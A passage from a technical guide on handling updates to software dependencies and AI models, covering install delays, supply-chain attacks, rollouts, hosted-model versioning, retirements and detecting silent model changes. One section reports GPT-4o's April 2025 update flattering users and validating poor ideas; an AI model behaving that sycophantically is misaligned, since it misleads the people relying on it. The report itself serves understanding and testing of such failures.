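A three-day delay is best in this example, but one day does almost as well, and a month is worse than no delay. The result depends heavily on *p*. If the software is exposed to the internet and *p* is ten times higher, each day of waiting costs €17,500, and one day becomes the best of the five choices.

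Savio's *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* uses a similar formula to argue against delays. In that model, an eight-day delay is worthwhile only if one malicious installation costs at least 12,000 times as much as leaving one known flaw open for a day. In the example above the ratio is about 7,100 (€500,000 to €70), so by Savio's calculation the insurance firm shouldn't wait eight days.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference. Savio's typical team updates once a week, so it avoids many short-lived attacks without a rule. Savio also assumes that a fifth of malicious releases stay hidden for 60 days on average, and a week's delay gives little protection against those. Both assumptions are reasonable for some firms, though Savio describes the inputs as guesses and thinks the true threshold could be anywhere from 6,000 to 30,000. In both calculations, a delay of about a day has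 very little downside. Savio concedes that a much longer wait can be worthwhile for a payment company, where a break-in might be catastrophic.

The main weakness of a fixed delay is that it treats every release alike, as both calculations do. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the firm's gateway, and the firm has a 5% chance of being attacked each day. Waiting one more day to install the fix costs €25,000 on average. If the fix itself has a one in a thousand chance of being malicious, installing it immediately costs €500 on average, so the firm should install it without waiting.

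### Delays in pip, uv, npm and update bots

Most major installers for Python and JavaScript can now enforce a delay. Update bots, which propose new versions to a project's developers, can do so too. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, compares the tools, which use at least fourteen names for the setting. These are the settings for seven days:

| Tool | Setting | Available since | How a security fix gets through |
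|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to P7D` | Version 26.1, 2026 | The user leaves out the option |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` | Version 0.9.17, December 2025 | A separate date for that package |
| npm | `min-release-age=7` | Version 11.10.0, February 2026 | A list of exempt packages |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | Version 10.16, September 2025 | A list of exempt packages |
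| Dependabot | `default-days: 7` | July 2025 | Automatically |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge: "7 days"` | 2019, under another name | Automatically |

pip also accepts a fixed date. That makes an installation repeatable, because pip will choose from the same releases every time, but if nobody moves the date forward, the firm has in effect carried out a freeze attack on itself. A relative delay such as `P7D` moves forward with the calendar. InfoQ (2026) reports a test in which the same option with four days correctly returned an older version of a package instead of one published more recently.

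The setting has the same name in pnpm and Bun, another JavaScript tool, but pnpm counts in minutes and Bun counts in seconds. An engineer who copies Bun's value for seven days, 604800, into pnpm gets a delay of 420 days.

Package managers don't always enforce a delay strictly. Since version 11, pnpm waits one day by default, but according to Santos-Grueiro it still installs a release newer than that if no older one fits. If the user sets the delay explicitly, recent versions refuse instead. Project settings also don't cover commands an engineer runs outside the project. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a single `pip install litellm` run there would have been enough to install the malware. The firm can cover these installs by enforcing the delay in its own registry.

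*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, to delay updates by the end of April 2026. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days. None of the 135 had abandoned the feature entirely. Many had added it because another tool warned them that it was missing, so better advice or a better default may matter more than extra options. Dependabot has since adopted a default delay of three days.

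### Letting security fixes through

Savio's practical objection to delays is stronger than the cost calculation. Suppose a package publishes a security fix today, and the firm's automatic checks scan for known flaws. The installer excludes the fix because it is too new, so the lockfile keeps the vulnerable version and the scan rejects it. Asking for the fixed version by number doesn't help, because uv reports that no such version is available. The project can't pass the checks until the delay ends or someone adds an exception.

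Dependabot avoids this by exempting updates that fix a published flaw. It also switches off the delay in pnpm and Yarn when it prepares such an update. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay automatically if the installed version has a known flaw. However, the tools can recognise only published flaws, and a project may fix a flaw without publishing it.

With uv and npm, users have to write exceptions to the delay themselves, and Savio expects that nobody will remove them. Over time the list would contain the packages that need security fixes most often, and the delay would no longer protect those packages. Cargo, Rust's package manager, plans to avoid such a list by letting users request one exact new version, which it records in the lockfile. The delay will still apply to the next version.

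The axios attack shows why an exception should name an exact version. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if its publication evidence is weaker than an earlier release's, for example because it lacks a provenance attestation. The rule blocked axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release. A user who exempted the whole package to get it would also have allowed 0.30.4, which came from the attacker. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempted whole packages from this rule.

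The same rule complements a delay fairly well. It would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day delay missed. But the attackers had enough access to get 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence. The rule also blocked an old security fix for the popular package semver because a maintainer had published it by hand. That release caused 14 of the 16 failures when Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular JavaScript packages. Rules based on a release's age or origin can easily hold back security fixes.

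### If everyone waits, who finds the attack?

Paterson objects that people who delay updates rely on others to install malicious releases first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited a week, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, and the attack might happen a week later.

William Woodruff, whose posts in late 2025 helped to popularise delaying updates, replied in carlana's forum thread on Paterson's essay that security companies scan new releases as soon as they appear and have a financial interest in finding malware first. On this view, people who wait rely more on these scans to catch malware than on early installers being infected. Scanners can download a release on the day it comes out even if no customer installs it for a week.

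The evidence mostly supports Woodruff. StepSecurity's software flagged the malicious axios release automatically, and a security researcher reported the October attack on LiteLLM within half an hour. But people noticed the March attack on LiteLLM because a bug overloaded their machines, although Woodruff also cites it as a success for scanners. Scanners have trouble with code that does nothing at first, and GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant.

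Paterson would move the waiting period to the registry. A new release would enter a public queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before anyone could install it normally. The registry would also notify the project's maintainers, who might realise they hadn't made it. This could have worked well in October, when LiteLLM's staff were asleep. Debian, a version of Linux, already has a similar delay. New packages normally wait two to ten days before moving from its unstable branch to its testing branch.

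A queue protects people who have never heard of delay settings, but it has a drawback that Paterson understates. If a security fix is visible in the queue, attackers can read it and work out the flaw before anyone can install it. The registry would need staff to speed up urgent fixes at any hour, as Debian's security team does.

Until registries offer a queue, the firm is justified in waiting. Becoming a victim would not help other users. If it wants to help them, the firm can run new releases on an isolated machine with no real secrets and report anything suspicious.

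### Starting with a small group

After the wait, the firm can use a staged rollout, in which a small group of servers, often called a canary, receives the new version first and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. Savio recommends a staged rollout instead of a long delay, with a tenth of the servers updating on the first day, because the firm's own traffic can reveal problems that other users would never encounter.

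The first group needs to be large enough to show a difference. Suppose customers complain about 1% of the old model's answers, and the firm wants to notice if the new model raises this to 2%. The firm needs about 850 conversations with the new model for an 80% chance of detecting the change, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new model, collecting that many takes more than a week. Crashes and empty answers are much easier to notice, often within minutes.

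This kind of testing is a poor defence against malicious releases, although Savio also presents it as one. Malware can steal keys from a single server, and canary servers that serve real customers normally have real keys. The firm should first run a new release without any keys, then install it on canary servers that have separate keys with low spending limits.

An automatic rollback returns the servers to the previous version if errors or slow answers exceed a fixed limit. This resembles a rollback attack, so the firm has to define in advance which older version is acceptable. The firm can store the manifest hashes of the current and previous versions in its deployment settings and restrict the rollback program to switching between those two. It should remove the older hash if it discovers a serious flaw in that version. If the update turns out to be malicious, the firm also has to replace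 its keys.

Rolling back also requires the old files, which a server may take a long time to download during an outage. The firm's compressed model is small enough that its servers can keep the last two or three versions.

### Updates that leave the weights unchanged

A new version number usually shows that a library has changed, but a model can behave quite differently even when its weights are identical.

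The tokenizer is the clearest example, because it turns text into the numbers that the model reads. Suppose the old tokenizer gives the word "flood" the number 8114, and a new one gives it 8115, which the model learned as "flow". The model will then read "flood" as "flow" in every question about floods. A smaller change, such as splitting amounts of money differently, might make the model slightly worse at sums, which would be much harder to notice.

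A corrected chat template can also change answers in ways the publisher didn't intend. It might alter the default instructions or where the firm's own instructions appear. The firm's adapter was trained with the old template and may work less well with a new one. A new version of the serving engine can change answers too if it handles templates or tokens differently.

The firm should therefore treat the weights, tokenizer, template, adapter, settings and engine as one release, with a single manifest that also lists the engine's image digest. It should update, test and roll back these parts together. Otherwise, a hurried engineer could restore last month's weights but leave the new tokenizer in place, causing a mix-and-match error without an attacker. During a rollout, each customer's conversation should stay on one version.

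Changes to the template and tokenizer are easier to test than changes to the weights. The firm can run a few thousand stored conversations through the old and new versions and compare the sequences of numbers that would reach the model. This takes minutes and doesn't require running the model. If the publisher claims to have fixed only the handling of empty messages, conversations without empty messages should produce identical sequences. An engineer still has to check the changed lines of the template for hidden conditions.

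A waiting period is harder to apply to models than to packages. The loading call for a Hugging Face model has no setting for a minimum age, and a date in a Git repository can come from the publisher's computer. Nesbitt describes a similar problem with GitHub's build steps, where Dependabot uses the date of the underlying commit, so a version prepared 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day delay. The firm's import job should count from the time it first detected a revision and restart the count for each new revision, because an owner can activate a hidden program with a later change to the template.

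Waiting to install an update also helps only if other people examine it in the meantime. Thousands of people and several companies examine a popular Python package in its first days, but a volunteer's compressed model may have only a few dozen downloads, and it may be that no one has read its template. A week without complaints is then hardly any evidence that the model is safe. The firm learns more by spending an hour comparing such a model's files with the laboratory's originals than by waiting another week.

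## Models that the provider updates behind an API

For hard questions, the assistant calls the hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The firm sends text and gets text back but never holds the weights, so it has no file to hash or scan, no signature to check and no old copy to restore. The provider runs the update channel, so the firm's main control is the model name it puts in each request.

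### Aliases and dated versions

An alias is a model name that the provider may repoint to a different model. A dated version should stay the same until the provider retires it, and its name usually includes a release date. For example, `gpt-4o` is an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` is a dated version. An alias is like a branch on Hugging Face Hub and a dated version is like a pinned revision, except that the firm can't check whether a dated version has stayed the same.

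Google's alias `gemini-flash-latest` shows how often the model behind one name can change. Google switched it to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Customers should get an email two weeks before such a switch, but an application that uses the alias will change models even if nobody reads it.

An alias can be hard to tell from a fixed version by its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for a dated version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed version. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, so an engineer who assumes that every name without a date is an alias will be wrong about its newer models.

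Many developers don't specify a fixed model version. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (*LLM Code Smells*, 2026) searched 692 open-source Python projects for careless ways of calling language models. In 381 of them (55.06%), at least one call lacked a fixed version, and the researchers' tool found 15,100 such calls. This was the most common of the nine problems they looked for.

The tool reads one file at a time, so it can wrongly flag a call if the project sets the version in another file. In a hand-checked sample, it raised 13 false alarms and missed 14 real cases. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total number of calls may be about right, but the share of projects is less certain because one false alarm is enough to count a whole project as affected. The team's earlier paper, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025),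 found the problem in only 72 of 200 projects (36%). The later study included less popular projects and used an extended version of the tool, so its higher share doesn't show that developers have become more careless.

The insurance firm should also check its gateway's settings, because a gateway library can send the provider an alias even when the application's code names a fixed version.

### What can change under a dated version

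Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. It may still change the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which chooses each piece of the answer. It warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Several parts of a hosted service could affect the insurance assistant in this way:

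| Part | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| System prompt added by the provider | Change the tone, or conflict with the firm's own instructions |
| Safety filters | Block a customer's harmless question about arson cover |
| Serving software | Cut off long answers or break calls to the firm's tools |
| Numerical precision | Make the model slightly less accurate, if the provider rounds its calculations more coarsely to save money |

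The differences aren't always minor. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in its serving systems that made some Claude answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, which involved numerical precision, could make the system drop the most likely next word. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users reported. Specifying a dated version would not have protected a customer from any of these faults.

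### Notice periods and retirement

Providers eventually retire dated versions too, mostly to free computing capacity for newer models. Their written commitments differ considerably.

| Provider | What a fixed name promises | Minimum notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consistent behaviour from a dated version | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
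| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | The same weights and configuration | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google, Gemini API | Stable models "usually don't change" | 2 weeks for previews; no minimum in its definition of stable models | They fail or go to another model |

OpenAI may give less than its ordinary six months' notice before shutting down a model if safety or compliance requires it. In an earlier version of its policy, *Deprecations*, it promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. It has also given less notice without explaining why. On 14 October 2026, it announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027.

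Customers who fine-tuned one of those models will lose their own version on the same day. They also can't put off training a replacement, because OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning stops accepting new jobs on 6 January. The insurance firm can keep using its adapter because it holds both the adapter and the open-weight model.

Anthropic gives close to its minimum notice before retiring a model. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November. For its newest models, it lists a date before which it doesn't expect to retire them, about a year after release. A firm that uses one of these models should therefore plan to test and adopt a replacement roughly once a year.

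Google can turn a fixed model version into an alias for a newer one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it announced that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as advance notice of a shutdown, but Google announced the deprecation and the rerouting in its release notes on the same day. It may have emailed its customers earlier.

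Google gave more notice of its next changes, but not much. In September, it had assured existing users of Gemini 2.5 that the models were not deprecated. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began sending requests for them to newer models on 1 December. The newer models have different prices and reject some older kinds of request. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, and Google will redirect requests for it on 15 December, after two weeks' notice.

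Like the redirects for renamed repositories on the Hub, rerouting avoids an outage but can hide the change from the firm. For an assistant that explains what a policy covers, an error is usually better than rerouting if the firm has a fallback ready.

The retirement schedule also depends on where the firm buys access. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own dates for Anthropic's models. Google's cloud platform has different rules from the Gemini API. On the cloud platform, Google sets a stable model's retirement date once the next version is out and blocks new users a month before that date. A provider can also postpone retirement. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* report that it moved one image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027.

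### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and the new version flattered users excessively. It praised poor ideas and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had made several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together these probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It hadn't announced the change in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

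OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day began restoring the old version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI controlled the updates, the fault reached a huge number of people at once, but OpenAI could also remove it within days without users having to install anything.

Nobody attacked OpenAI, and a signature on the new weights would have been valid. The ChatGPT update did not include developers who used a dated version through the API, but the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` was meant to follow ChatGPT's current model. The insurance firm's own tests could also miss this kind of problem. A flattering model may answer "Does my policy cover floods?" correctly, yet agree with a customer who writes, "I'm sure my policy covers floods, so please confirm it," so the firm needs to test both kinds of message.

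### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's arrangements now amount to licensing in practice, although the executive order behind them disclaims any licensing requirement.

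Customers who depended on those models needed another model that they had already tested, ideally one that the same order couldn't affect. A 60-day notice period didn't help them, because a provider's promise can't override a government order. A dated version didn't help either, since it only specifies which model should respond.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

The easiest check is to record the model name that the provider returns with each answer. This can reveal a change that the provider reports, such as a rerouted request, but not a silent one.

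Asking the same question every day and comparing the answers is an unreliable way to detect an update, because an unchanged model can give different answers. Even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, small differences in how the server groups its calculations can change a word and everything after it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers.

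Researchers therefore compare collections of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) sample answers from a trusted copy of a model and from the API, then test whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, their test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, 77.4% of the time. When they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's released weights. A firm using a closed model has no trusted copy, but it can compare new answers with those it stored when it approved the model.

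A cruder substitution, such as a reseller charging for an expensive model and delivering a cheap one, takes fewer questions to detect. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) distinguishes 42 known model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. It is less suited to detecting a small change within one version.

The most sensitive methods use the probabilities that some APIs report for each possible next token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and averages the reported probabilities. It could detect one step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Their follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), needs only the model's text. It uses prompts on which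 two answers are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

These techniques may become harder to use. Not every provider reports probabilities, and the follow-up method relies on a low temperature. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its newest API version in October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. (Chenail-Larcher and colleagues advise developers always to set a temperature explicitly, which now produces an error in that version of Anthropic's API.)

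A dishonest provider is harder to catch than a careless one because it could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, or use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based on text alone often missed such tricks and subtle compression. They also found probabilities unreliable for comparing a service with a reference copy, because the same model produces different values on different hardware and software. Chauvin and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by comparing a service with its own earlier results.

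Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware a stronger solution. A special processor would sign a statement identifying the model it had loaded, and the customer could check the statement without seeing the weights. This would restore something like a signature check for hosted models, but only if providers agreed to offer it.

Even a reliable alarm shows only that something changed. The change might be a harmless software update, so the firm should then test whether the assistant still does its job.

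### How many tests it takes

Suppose the current version passes 95% of the firm's tests, and the firm wants to notice if a new version passes only 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, the number of tests per version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these pass rates,

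*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055.

The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Tests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | about 140 |
| 95% | 92% | about 1,055 |
| 95% | 94% | about 8,150 |

A team that tries 50 questions and sees no obvious problem has therefore learned little about a three-point drop.

Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number needed to detect a change, because only the questions on which their results differ count. If the pass rate falls from 95% to 92% because 4% of all questions change from pass to fail and 1% change from fail to pass, about 430 questions are enough to detect the drop.

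Running 1,055 tests costs about $15 if each uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at the prices Releasebot lists for Gemini 4 Carbon ($4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens). Marking the answers by hand would cost more, because a person who needs a minute for each would spend about 35 hours on two sets of 1,055. The firm should therefore use questions that a program can mark wherever possible.

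If the firm repeats the test every month with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, even if the model never changes. The firm can rerun the test with fresh questions before it acts on an alarm.

### Acceptance tests and a tested fallback

The firm uses an acceptance test to decide whether a new version may replace the old one. It should set the pass mark before it sees the results and score different tasks separately. A new model might explain policies better but make more mistakes when it calls the refund tool, and an average score would hide this. The firm should also measure speed and cost, as OpenAI recommends, since a more capable model may use far more tokens on each question.

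The firm has to run the old version through the tests before the provider retires it, because afterward the firm will have only the answers it stored. OpenAI's API reports a model's shutdown date once one is set, so a daily script can warn the firm's engineers in time. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, which helps them find forgotten programs that still call an old version.

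In a post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer explained that its system used a model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes were a serious risk. But the customer had built this system on a preview version, the kind that providers retire with the least notice.

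Fallbacks also need regular testing. In June 2026 a developer reported on the same forum that a paid document-reading service had stopped working (*Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*). The service then tried two older Gemini models, but both returned errors because Google had shut them down on 1 June, as it had announced in February. A third fallback was still running but cut its answers short, so none of the three could do the job.

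The insurance firm could use its own 27-billion-weight model as a fallback. It may be weaker on hard questions, but no provider can retire the firm's copy. Once a month, the firm could send real requests through the gateway to the fallback to check that the prompts and tools still work. If the model can't handle some questions safely, the assistant should pass them to an employee.

### What to put in the contract

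The firm can ask the provider for:

- a fixed version until a stated date;
- an error instead of a different model after retirement;
- notice of significant changes to filters, serving software or numerical precision;
- a period in which both the old and new versions are available for testing;
- prompt notice of faults that affected the quality of answers.

OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A small insurer has little bargaining power and may have to accept the standard terms, but it can compare providers' terms before choosing one and avoid building anything that depends on a single model's quirks. If the assistant supports a function that counts as critical under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the insurer also needs a plan for leaving the provider.

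### Who should decide when a hosted model changes?

The best argument for letting the provider decide is speed. When a provider finds a way to trick its model into revealing customers' data, it can block the method for everyone the same day. A fix takes much longer to reach everyone when customers have to install it themselves, as the slow uptake of the Transformers fix showed. The provider also sees misuse across all its customers. Finally, running every old version forever would take computing capacity away from new ones.

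But the provider can't know what a change will do to each customer's application. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update and still missed a fault that many users noticed immediately. Because the insurance firm has its own instructions, tools and legal duties, an update that improves answers on average may make its assistant's answers worse. The firm, not the provider, has to explain to a customer why the assistant promised flood cover.

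Providers and customers can share control over updates. An urgent fix often doesn't require new weights, so providers can update filters immediately and tell customers when a change is likely to affect them. They can release new weights under a new name and let each customer switch within a set period. Anthropic's written policy is close to this, although 60 days is short for a firm that needs legal approval as well as tests. Rerouting requests for a stable model on the day of the announcement is hard to justify unless the old model is dangerous.

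A customer's control over a hosted model is always temporary. If a firm needs to keep the same model for five years, perhaps to reproduce old decisions in a dispute, it has to choose one whose weights it can store and run itself.
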